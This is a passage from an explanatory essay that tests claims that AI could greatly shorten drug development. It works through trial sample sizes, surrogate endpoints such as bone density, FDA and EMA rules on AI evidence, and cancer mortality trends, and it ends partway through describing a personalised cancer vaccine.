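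AI may save more time in the gaps between trials. Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, argues in Applied Clinical Trials that AI may be most useful for coordinating whole drug programmes, so that decisions, staff and documents are ready when one phase ends. He does not report any measured time savings, and IQVIA sells services of this kind.

Some companies have made faster trials their whole business. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one of them, Formation Bio, as using AI to speed up testing rather than discovery. When its chief executive, Ben Liu, offered a promising drug to a large company, he was told, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute" (Century of Bio, *AI Versus Eroom's Law*).

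If AI halved the time spent on start-up, recruitment and close-out, an average trial outside cancer would take about two years instead of three. If AI eliminated those stages entirely, treatment and follow-up would still take about a year. Amodei allows the same amount of time for a drug's whole development, which usually requires three trials.

### What a stronger drug saves

Amodei's argument about effect size has a firm mathematical basis. Patients differ from each other, and some get better or worse whatever they take. To see a drug's effect through this variation, researchers compare the average result in two groups. The number of patients they need in each group is roughly

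**n = 16 / d²**

Here *d* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The 16 comes from two conventions. The trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and, if the drug does nothing, at most a 5 percent chance of a result that looks like an effect.

Suppose that patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a drug lowers it by 3 points, *d* is 0.2 and the trial needs 400 patients per group. If the drug lowers it by 6 points, the trial needs 100 per group, and at 12 points it needs only 25. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients by three quarters because the sample-size formula divides by *d* squared.

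The time saved is much smaller. In the hypothetical trial below, hospitals recruit 40 patients a month and follow each one for a year. Start-up and close-out take seven months, as in Getz's averages.

| Effect (*d*) | Patients in both groups | Recruitment | Follow-up of the last patient | Start-up and close-out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 800 | 20 months | 12 months | 7 months | 39 months |
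| 0.4 | 200 | 5 months | 12 months | 7 months | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 50 | 1 month | 12 months | 7 months | 20 months |

A trial of a drug four times as strong needs one sixteenth as many patients but still takes about half as long. If each patient needed three years of follow-up, the same improvement would shorten the trial by only 30 percent, from 63 months to 44. The formula gives the number of patients to measure, but when to measure them depends on the disease. To learn whether a treatment keeps people free of cancer for five years, researchers must wait five years, whether they follow 50 patients or 5,000.

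Trials can be short when doctors can see or measure an illness directly, as those of sofosbuvir and zasocitinib were. For such illnesses, a reader responding to Teslo at Asimov Press was right to object that nobody would insist on a 15-year study if a new drug for a chronic disease left every patient perfectly healthy within months. Teslo also notes that researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. The objection applies much less to drugs meant to prevent illness, because treated and untreated patients both look healthy at first.

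The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's main example of speed, had a large effect that could be measured quickly, but they still had large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in the middle of a pandemic, so enough of them caught the virus within months to show that the vaccine worked. Even then, the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose.

Testing for safety can also require more patients than the formula suggests. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one in a hundred users, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the 25 people in a trial will have it. Harm that builds up slowly may not appear in a short trial, however large. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) adds that an algorithm's prediction, however confident, can't replace a trial if no one has tested the drug's target in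 people before.

### The case of osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that strengthen the rats' bones usually strengthen people's too. Teslo reports that 83.7 percent of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 percent across all diseases. AI developers hope to predict how drugs will work in people similarly well for other diseases.

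The exact success rate depends on what one counts. The data firm GlobalData puts it at 83 percent for osteoporosis after menopause but only 67 percent for osteoporosis in general, according to two separate items in Pharmaceutical Technology. Some of the success may come from companies choosing only their best candidates for such expensive trials.

Trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. They are this large and long because the endpoint is broken bones, and even people at high risk seldom break one in a given year. Although the disease has a good animal model and millions of patients, Teslo counts only two drug candidates in late-stage development. The most recent new drug, romosozumab, was approved in 2019.

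Teslo's example shows that a high success rate doesn't make trials short, because a drug can be almost certain to work and still have only a moderate effect. Amodei's claim is about large effects, and a second formula shows how much they would help. When the endpoint is an event such as a fracture, a trial needs about 31 / (ln *h*)² events, where *h* is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The figures below assume that 1 percent of the comparison group has a fracture each year and that nobody drops out.

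| Fractures the drug prevents | Fractures needed | Patients for a three-year trial | Patients for a one-year trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 380 | 14,500 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 65 | 2,900 | 8,700 |
| 75% | 16 | 870 | 2,600 |

The first row resembles the trials that companies run. In the last row, a one-year trial becomes practical, which supports Amodei. However, the new drug has to be that much better than whatever the comparison group takes. IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study from an American think tank, quotes the Harvard bone researcher Mary Bouxsein, who argued in 2008 that partly effective treatments had made it harder to prove the value of new ones. If the comparison group takes a drug that already halves the risk, the trial needs about twice as many patients to show the same percentage improvement.

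The one-year column also holds only if the drug works fully from the first day and does no harm later. Merck's drug odanacatib shows why companies can't count on that. It reduced fractures as intended in a programme that lasted 12 years and enrolled more than 16,000 women. A later safety analysis found a higher risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned the drug after spending about $1.6 billion in today's money. A short trial with a few hundred patients could easily have missed the strokes.

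Long trials also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA had accepted a quicker measurement instead of survival in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. According to the study's estimate, getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent, partly because the company would have more years of sales before its patent expired.

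Trial costs may not be the only reason for the lack of osteoporosis drugs. IFP reports that fewer than 15 percent of fracture patients receive treatment, and that romosozumab sold poorly because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart problems. A company might reasonably doubt that a new drug would sell, even if trials were cheap. But developers and investors told IFP that the cost of fracture trials was holding back promising ideas.

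### Measuring something sooner

When the outcome that matters takes too long to appear, researchers can sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that predicts that outcome. Companies can win approval for a blood pressure drug by showing that it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes and heart attacks. Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) gives diabetes as another example, where trials measure long-term blood sugar rather than damage to the eyes or kidneys. Transformer points out that Amodei and Teslo disagree about how demanding trials should be, but both want better endpoints.

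Bone density is the obvious surrogate for fractures, and doctors have measured it with a routine scan since the 1980s. Regulators used to accept it, but then a large trial found that fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures. Fluoride had changed the chemistry of the bone and made it more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to count fractures instead.

In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics set up the SABRE project to find out whether trials could use bone density in place of fractures after all. They needed no new trials, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had measured both. The team eventually collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials run by about 15 companies, according to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint* by ASBMR, the American bone research society that supported the project.

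To validate a surrogate, researchers calculate how much the drug in each trial changed the surrogate and the real outcome, then compare the trials. If bone density is a good surrogate, the drugs that raised it most should also have prevented the most fractures. The usual measure is R², which is 1 if the change in density perfectly predicts the reduction in fractures and 0 if it predicts nothing. Many researchers consider anything above 0.65 strong. At least one measurement of density was above 0.65 for fractures of the spine and for fractures elsewhere. Hip fractures were too rare for such a clear result, so the team calculated a threshold instead. A drug that raises hip density by 3.18 percent should significantly reduce hip fractures.

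Even good surrogates are imperfect. Diastolic blood pressure, which regulators have long accepted as a surrogate for stroke, has an R² of only 0.58, according to IFP. The fluoride trial also raised the worry that a surrogate might work for one kind of drug and fail for another. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the SABRE data and found that the link between bone density and fracture risk held for drugs that work in different ways.

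The FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate for fractures on 19 December 2025, twelve years after the SABRE project began. Finding the data and getting permission to use it took most of the first five years. Some records had changed hands several times as companies merged or sold drugs, and each owner had its own legal conditions. The FDA's qualification process took the other seven. SABRE spent about $2 million in all, less than half a percent of the cost of one fracture trial.

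IFP expects trials using bone density to need 500 to 1,000 patients, cost under $100 million and take less than 18 months. The time estimate looks too optimistic. The FDA (2025) approved the change in hip density after 24 months as the surrogate, so a trial that relies on it must follow every patient for two years. The new endpoint makes trials far smaller and cheaper, but they still take longer than Amodei's one year.

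### Why AI needs the trials

In June, Amodei said AI could help develop new surrogate endpoints, which he called particularly important for ageing and diseases that destroy nerve cells. AI could search millions of blood tests and scans for early signs of later illness, but regulators would still have to decide whether to accept what it found.

Even when a surrogate predicts illness, researchers need trials to learn whether changing it also changes the outcome. In those trials, a drug must change the surrogate, and researchers must wait to see what happens to the outcome. A program trained on medical records would easily have discovered that people with dense bones have fewer fractures, but it would not have discovered the problem with fluoride. Each trial in SABRE's comparison counts as roughly one data point, however many patients it had. A better analysis can get more out of those 52 points,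 but it can't add to them.

Some of those points have to come from drugs that worked. No treatment has ever prevented dementia, for example, so researchers can't check whether a change in the surrogate predicts prevention. Trials of the first drug that does prevent it will have to run long enough to see who develops dementia.

Teslo therefore wants more small, early trials, as a source of knowledge as well as a test of drugs. Within months, researchers can try several doses, take many measurements and learn how the disease responds. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* presents such trials as part of the answer to Eroom's law, the observation that the cost of bringing a drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s. Early trials would also supply some of the human data that AI models need. But they seldom last long enough to record fractures, dementia or death, so they can suggest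 a surrogate measure for a slow disease but usually can't validate it.

Where earlier trials stored blood or scans, researchers could save years by measuring a new marker in them and comparing it with outcomes they already know. AI could do much of that analysis, though the samples and records belong to many companies, as SABRE's did. Without stored samples or scans, researchers would need new trials to check the marker. If AI proposed one at the start of 2027 and those trials took five years, the results would arrive in 2032. If validation and approval then took two years, instead of SABRE's twelve, the first trials to rely on the marker could begin in 2034. If patients needed two years of follow-up, as they do for bone density, those trials would not finish before 2036, even if recruitment took no time.

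## Changing how drugs are approved

Amodei hopes new methods of testing drugs can avoid a wait like the twelve years SABRE needed for bone density. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks drug regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI in place of slow experiments. Companies could then use each method as soon as it works.

### What Amodei asked for

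Amodei worries that regulators will hold back medical progress, though much of the essay argues for stricter regulation of AI itself, including government power to block the release of dangerous models. He expects AI to lead to many more drug candidates for regulators to review, some for diseases that have never been treated successfully and some that are entirely new kinds of therapy. His estimate of 7 to 8 years for the regulatory pipeline covers both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union. He blames the delay partly on the agencies' assumption that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems.

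For now that assumption is correct, and the trial results of AI-discovered drugs don't yet give regulators a good reason to relax it.

Most of Amodei's proposal is about using AI to test drugs, whether or not AI discovered them, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* summarises it as faster approval for drugs discovered by AI. Amodei also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval" but doesn't describe any. The FDA has had an accelerated approval route since 1992. It can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must confirm the benefit afterwards.

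### Six uses of AI in testing

Amodei first lists models that estimate how quickly the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and how strongly the drug acts at each concentration. Regulators have long accepted conventional models of this kind for some questions, such as whether two drugs interfere with each other. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* includes a final international guideline on using models in drug development, dated 3 June 2026.

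AI could also predict whether a drug is poisonous. Developers of ordinary chemical drugs have usually tested them in two animal species, and a reliable prediction might let them use only one. FDA staff have accepted an AI model of the human liver into a programme for evaluating new methods, but haven't yet qualified it for use.

Choosing doses more accurately would let researchers try fewer of them in trials. In June the FDA issued draft guidance on using computer models of the body to set the first dose given to people. Researchers still have to run trials to find out whether the dose is right.

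The fourth use is validating biomarkers. The closest tool regulators have accepted is AIM-NASH, a program that helps pathologists score liver damage in trials for MASH, an inflammatory liver disease. In March 2025 it became the first AI-based method to receive a qualification opinion from EMA, which means the agency will accept the program's results as scientifically valid. The developers trained it on more than 100,000 notes by 59 pathologists, who had examined over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. One pathologist checking the program's readings gave more consistent scores than the usual panel of three. The developers can't modify the model, and major changes may require a new qualification. FDA (2025) qualified the same tool that December. AIM-NASH measures a known sign of disease more consistently, which can make trials smaller, but it doesn't establish a new one.

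Synthetic control groups could reduce the number of volunteers a trial needs. Researchers would compare treated patients with records of similar untreated patients, or with a model's forecast of how the treated patients would have fared without the drug. Regulators already accept comparisons with records for some rare diseases. In 2017 the FDA approved Brineura, for a fatal childhood brain disease, after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated ones from an earlier study. The comparison worked because untreated children decline quickly and predictably. When the course of a disease varies more between patients, a difference between the groups may come from how the patients were chosen instead of from the drug.

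AI could also help to develop surrogate endpoints. Here acceptance has barely begun. Even the SABRE team relied on conventional statistics.

Regulators have therefore gone furthest in accepting the uses that save the least time. Better predictions of dose and toxicity mostly shorten the work before Phase II, while synthetic controls and surrogate endpoints could shorten the long trials that follow.

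### Rules for AI evidence

The FDA had already started on the kind of standard Amodei wants. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, from the FDA, says that the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on when companies may rely on an AI model's output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process in which the company first defines exactly what it will use the model for. The required proof then depends on the risk, meaning how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a mistake could do.

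In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial volunteers can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The decision would depend on the model alone, and an error could kill someone, so the company needs very strong evidence that the model is reliable. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. A company can use any method to find a molecule, because trials then test the molecule itself.

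In January 2026 the two agencies agreed on ten broad principles for using AI throughout a medicine's life. The EMA is developing its own guidelines from these principles and a 2024 discussion paper. New EU pharmaceutical legislation also allows developers to try AI methods in a controlled setting. The EMA has for years let companies submit results from alternatives to animal tests alongside the usual studies, so that its experts can compare the two.

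The FDA has moved further on reducing animal testing. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), which oversees the FDA, notes that developing one antibody drug can use hundreds of animals. The FDA now proposes to drop animal studies that add little, such as when human data already exist or the drug belongs to a well-understood class.

| Date | FDA measure | What it would change | Status in late 2026 |
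| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Guidance on AI evidence | How companies show that a model is reliable | Draft |
| December 2025 | Guidance on antibody safety | Fewer animal studies | Draft |
| January 2026 | Guidance on Bayesian statistics | Trials could draw more on earlier data | Draft |
| March 2026 | Guidance on alternatives to animal tests | Cell and computer methods could replace some studies | Draft |
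| April 2026 | Pilot of AI in early trials | Faster dosing and safety decisions | Proposed |
| June 2026 | Guideline on models in drug development | A common standard across countries | Final |
| June 2026 | Guidance on proof of effectiveness | One good trial plus supporting evidence could be enough | Revised draft |
| September 2026 | Pilot for first human trials | Outside experts help prepare applications | Applications closed 30 October |

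Companies often follow draft guidance, and even final guidance doesn't bind them. But a draft gives them less assurance that the FDA will accept a costly new method, especially when the agency's leaders keep changing.

### Shorter routes to approval

Accepting one large trial instead of two would save less time than it appears to, because companies often run their two Phase III trials at the same time. It would mainly reduce the money and volunteers needed, which would help if AI produced many more drug candidates.

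In 2025 the FDA also began offering vouchers to companies whose drugs served national priorities, promising them a decision within one or two months. It shelved the controversial programme in November 2026, according to RAPS's *This Week*. A month earlier the agency had announced a new framework for rare disease drugs. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that one analyst thought the framework might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

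The EMA can shorten its assessment from 210 days to 150 for important medicines, not counting the time companies take to answer questions. It can also give conditional approval on less complete data if patients urgently need the drug, and then require further studies.

Even if every drug received a decision in two months, the sixteen-year path from target to approval would still take almost fifteen.

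### Early trials and the Australian scheme

Companies in the United States must apply to the FDA before Phase I, but most in Australia only have to notify the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), by submitting an online form and paying a fee. According to the TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) scheme*, the agency does not evaluate trial data at this point, and recruitment can begin before it acknowledges the form. An ethics committee and the hospital or other institution must both approve the trial. The TGA can inspect trials and stop unsafe ones, and it reviews data in advance for some high-risk biological treatments.

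The evidence on the scheme's speed is thin. HHS says that Australian trials can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits the final plan. Its only source is a white paper, apparently from 2016, by Novotech, a company that runs trials for drug developers. Teslo estimates from informal interviews with people in the industry that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones.

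Copying the scheme would remove the FDA's 30-day wait, but most of the American delay comes before and after it. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its application. Some of this time goes to necessary laboratory work, but some goes to unnecessary work because the FDA has never clearly explained what it needs at this stage. For example, companies submit more than six months of data on a drug's stability when the FDA only asks for enough to cover the trial. After the application, ethics reviews and contracts can take up to 13 more months.

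Teslo wants notification to become the normal route for most first trials of ordinary chemical drugs in the United States, with stronger ethics committees taking over the scientific review. The FDA has chosen a milder reform. In September it launched a pilot in which universities and other research institutions help companies prepare their applications and FDA staff review each part as it arrives, though the agency still makes the decision (FDA, 2026). In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA also says that Phase I trials take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. This compares an American maximum with what seems to be a typical Chinese figure.

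The FDA expects clearer requirements to save 6 to 12 months, or 3 to 6 percent of the sixteen-year path. The health department estimates that its whole plan could halve the time trials take in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Halving all three phases would save about four and a half years. But many of the measures start with early trials, and none of them shortens the time researchers must wait for a slow disease to develop.

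The separate AI pilot could shorten the gaps between phases. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) proposes using AI to recruit patients, adjust doses, watch for side effects and decide sooner whether to move on to Phase II. The agency asked the public how to run the pilot and measure its success. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that, by July, companies and academics had replied that the FDA should first clarify its aims. Two other trials are already testing a related idea, in which the FDA receives key results while the trial is still running. One is an Amgen trial in lung cancer, according to ReachMD.

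### Too few reviewers

Staff shortages at the FDA make Amodei's warning about overload look more serious. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency lost many of its staff in 2025 and had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. If AI led to five times as many applications to start human trials, the remaining reviewers would still have only 30 days to review each one.

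The FDA could use AI to help its reviewers, but leadership turnover has left the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). On 1 December, Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time. Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

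### The case for caution

Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, agree with Amodei that regulators should drop tests from which they learn nothing. Writing for the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, they propose that regulators state the uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. Laboratory comparisons can often show that a near copy of an existing biological drug will work like the original, so another trial in patients adds little information, unlike a trial of a drug for an untested target.

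They also want regulators to check any model used for approval against real patients' outcomes, not merely against other models, because two models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Reviewers should be able to see a model's training data, assumptions and the ways it fails, and monitoring should continue after approval.

Doctors have often been wrong about what a promising measurement meant. In the 1980s, they gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in a large American trial of two of the drugs, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

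Pfizer's torcetrapib seemed even more likely to succeed. It raised "good" cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 percent. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 in the other group, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. A model that predicted only the drug's effect on cholesterol, however accurately, would have missed the increase in deaths.

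Pfizer discovered the problem before approval, but with accelerated approval, patients may take an ineffective drug for years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, using the timing of delivery as a surrogate for the baby's health. A later trial in about 1,700 women found no improvement in either, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

People also die waiting for better treatments, as Amodei knows from his father's death. But when a drug has a large effect only on a surrogate measure, regulators still have to ask whether patients will benefit. Torcetrapib, for example, improved cholesterol levels but increased deaths in a large trial.

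### From approval to patients

Approval lets a company sell a drug, but someone still has to make it and pay for it. More than half of new drugs launch first in the United States, according to HHS. In Europe, national health systems usually decide after approval whether a drug is worth its price. A survey by the European drug industry found that patients waited an average of more than a year and a half after approval for access.

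Limited factory capacity can cause drug shortages even in rich countries. Demand for the obesity and diabetes drug semaglutide was so high that the United States had a shortage from 2022 until February 2025. Some new cancer treatments are even harder to produce in quantity, because technicians make each dose from the patient's own immune cells. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of fast development, but a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

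Amodei allowed for some of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. By that estimate, the other half would take longer.

Sofosbuvir shows how much price matters. It cost $84,000 per patient when it went on sale in the United States. Treating all roughly three million Americans with hepatitis C at that price would have cost about $250 billion, nearly as much as the country then spent annually on prescription drugs from pharmacies. Many state health programmes responded by paying only for patients whose livers were already badly damaged.

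Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a price of about $900. Egyptian companies later made cheaper versions, and in 2018 and 2019 the government tested about 50 million people for the virus. The share of Egyptians infected fell from about 10 percent to under half a percent in little more than a decade. In the United States, where prices had also fallen sharply, government researchers found in 2023 that only about a third of people diagnosed over the previous ten years had cleared the virus.

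## What faster research could do for cancer

Cancer is the only disease for which Amodei put a figure on the improvement he expects. In the 2024 essay, he wrote that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2 percent a year for several decades, which he took to mean that medicine would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. With powerful AI, he thought reductions of 95 percent or more in deaths and new cases "seem possible" within 5 to 10 years. He also called cancer probably the hardest disease on his list to destroy completely. The November 2026 investor video is much less cautious, with cancer becoming a relic of the past in less than a decade. Even if cancer deaths in the United States fell by 95 percent, the disease would still kill about 31,000 Americans a year, as many as liver cancer kills now.

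### Deaths, new cases and survival

The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates that doctors will diagnose 2.1 million new cancers in the United States in 2026 and that about 626,000 people will die of the disease. Because cancer is more common in older people, statisticians adjust the death rate for age before comparing years. The adjusted rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34 percent by 2023, an average of 1.3 percent a year over the whole period and 1.5 percent over its last decade. Amodei's figure of 2 percent matches only the best recent years. The rate fell 2.1 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *NCI reports downward trend in U.S. cancer deaths*.

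Progress in the rest of the world has been slower. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* reports that the age-adjusted death rate fell 23.9 percent over 33 years, or about 0.8 percent a year. Deaths rose 74 percent over the same period because the population grew and aged. In lower-middle-income countries, even the adjusted rate rose.

New cases of cancer have not fallen along with deaths. The National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation* (2025) found that the rate of new diagnoses among American men stopped falling in 2013, while the rate among women rose slowly almost every year from 2003 to 2021. Breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer are becoming more common, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026).

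No existing trend therefore supports Amodei's prediction of a 95 percent fall in new cases. Only prevention could bring it about, since a patient whom doctors cure still counts as a new case. Prevention would have to work on tumours that already exist, because many cancers grow for ten years or more before anyone notices them, and some of those that doctors will find in 2036 are already growing. Amodei is most excited about drugs that would destroy a cancer at a very early stage, which is the kind of treatment such a fall would require.

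Survival has improved most for people with the deadliest cancers. The figures below, from *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), compare the survival of cancer patients with that of other people of the same age.

| Cancer | Five-year survival, mid-1990s | Five-year survival, diagnosed 2015–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cancers | 63% | 70% |
| All cancers that had spread to distant organs | 17% | 35% |
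| Myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow | 32% | 62% |
| Melanoma that had spread to distant organs | 16% | 35% |
| Liver | 7% | 22% |
| Lung cancer that had spread to distant organs | 2% | 10% |

Survival figures can overstate medical progress. If doctors find a man's tumour when he is 67 and he dies of it at 70, he survived three years. If a scan had found the same tumour when he was 64, he would count as a five-year survivor, even if he still died at 70. The American Cancer Society therefore treats the death rate as the best measure of progress.

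### What a fall of 2 percent a year adds up to

A death rate that falls by 2 percent a year is 18 percent lower after ten years and 87 percent lower after a hundred. If AI made it fall ten times as fast, by 20 percent a year, it would be 89 percent lower after ten years. Reaching Amodei's figure of 95 percent would take more than 13 years at that pace. Fifty years of progress at the ordinary rate, the lower end of his estimate for the "compressed century", would lower the death rate by only 64 percent.

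The table repeats the calculation with the more recent pace of 1.5 percent a year and adds two less generous cases.

| What happens | Fall in the death rate, starting from 2% a year | Starting from 1.5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old pace for ten years | 18% | 14% |
| The old pace for a hundred years | 87% | 78% |
| Ten times the pace for ten years | 89% | 80% |
| The old pace for eight years, then ten times the pace for two | 46% | 36% |
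| Ten years in which only treatment improves ten times as fast | 44% | 35% |

The 89 percent figure depends on faster research saving lives from the first day. If trials take as long as they do now, drugs that powerful AI helps create from 2027 would not reach patients until the end of 2034, and the decade's results would be closer to those in the fourth row. The figure also depends on the remaining cancers being no harder to beat than those medicine has already dealt with.

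The last row depends on where the past gains came from. In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) used computer models of the American population to estimate how many people would have died of five common cancers without any progress since the 1970s. They concluded that progress had averted 5.94 million deaths, only a fifth of them through better treatment and 3.39 million through less smoking.

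| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Share due to prevention or screening | Share due to treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate (from 1990) | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |

In the US government's national health survey, the share of adults who smoked fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023. Research helped by exposing the danger, but taxes, bans and millions of people's decisions to quit accounted for most of the rest of the decline. Ten times as much laboratory work probably would not have made smoking fall ten times as fast. Amodei himself counts people's willingness to change their habits among the limits on what intelligence can do.

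Treatment probably accounts for more than one-fifth of progress now. Goddard and colleagues left out many deadly cancers, and good drugs for lung cancer arrived only near the end of the period they studied. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that the lung cancer death rate among American men fell by 4.4 percent a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with 2.3 percent a year from 1999 to 2011. If treatment now produced half of all progress, making progress in treatment alone ten times faster would cut the death rate by 69 percent in ten years.

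AI could also help invent new kinds of prevention. But the American Cancer Society estimates that at least 40 percent of new cancers in American adults are already avoidable, including the 19 percent linked to cigarettes.

### More than 200 diseases

Cancer is over 200 diseases, according to Transformer, each affecting different cells and organs. Lung cancer causes a fifth of American cancer deaths, and the five deadliest types together cause half. If scientists cured every cancer except pancreatic cancer, and made no progress on that one, total cancer deaths would fall by 92 percent, short of Amodei's 95 percent. Ending deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, would lower the total by 1.4 percent, or roughly one ordinary year's progress.

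Even tumours in the same organ can need different drugs. Many breast cancers need the hormone oestrogen to grow, and doctors can treat them with drugs that block it. Those drugs don't work against breast cancers that grow without oestrogen.

The cells within a single tumour also differ from one another, because cancer cells pick up new mutations as they divide. A tumour a centimetre across may hold a billion cells. If one in ten million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, the drug will kill all the others and the tumour will disappear from the scan, but 100 cells will survive. If their number then doubles every month, the tumour will be back to its old size in about two years, and the drug will no longer work.

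Doctors try to prevent this by giving several drugs at once. If one cell in ten million resists each of two drugs, and the mutations are unrelated, only one cell in 100 trillion will resist both, and a small tumour probably contains none. Drug combinations cure most children with the most common childhood leukaemia. They work less well when a cancer has spread and has many more cells, or when one mutation protects against both drugs. Side effects also limit how much treatment patients can tolerate.

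Lung cancer shows how long researchers can spend trying to overcome drug resistance. Some lung tumours depend on a faulty version of a protein called EGFR, and the first drugs that blocked it usually held the disease back for about a year. In 2005, researchers found the mutation behind roughly half of the relapses. Osimertinib, a drug that works despite that mutation, wasn't approved until 2015. That same year, researchers described another mutation that makes tumours resistant to osimertinib.

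AI could probably have shortened those ten years, since it is best at designing molecules for known targets. It might also predict the next mutation, because laboratories can make and test thousands of altered versions of a protein in advance. But tumours have other ways to escape, such as switching to a different growth signal, and researchers often discover these only when patients relapse. Transformer describes how little researchers can see at that point. A biopsy captures some of the tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so no one can watch the same cells evolve.

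### What "cure" can mean

When tests no longer find any cancer, the patient is in remission. If the cancer does not return for long enough, doctors may call the patient cured, as they do for most testicular cancers. Amodei counts some leukaemias as largely cured because of CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer.

Other patients live with a cancer that never goes away. Since 2001, people with chronic myeloid leukaemia have been able to control it with a daily pill, and many now live about as long as people without the disease. Rebecca Siegel, who led the American Cancer Society's 2026 statistical report, says research has turned many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease".

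That kind of success could cut the death rate by 95 percent while the number of people living with cancer rose. About 18.6 million Americans alive at the start of 2025 had a history of invasive cancer. To make cancer a relic, as scurvy is, medicine would have to prevent it. It has come closest with cervical cancer, by vaccinating against the virus that causes nearly all cases and removing abnormal cells before they become tumours.

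### A vaccine for one patient's tumour

A major cancer trial in 2026 tested intismeran, a vaccine from the American companies Moderna and Merck for people who already have cancer. The vaccine is different for every patient and is meant to teach the immune system to recognise that patient's tumour.

Mutations change some of a tumour's proteins, and cancer cells display fragments of the altered proteins, called neoantigens, on their surface. Immune cells can learn to attack cells that carry them. To make the vaccine, Moderna reads the genes of the tumour and of the patient's healthy cells and lists the differences. An algorithm then predicts which mutations will produce neoantigens that the patient's immune system can recognise and respond to. The company selects up to 34 neoantigens and encodes them in a strand of mRNA, the same kind of molecule as in its COVID-19 vaccine. Patients also take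 Keytruda, a drug that stops tumours from switching off the immune attack.

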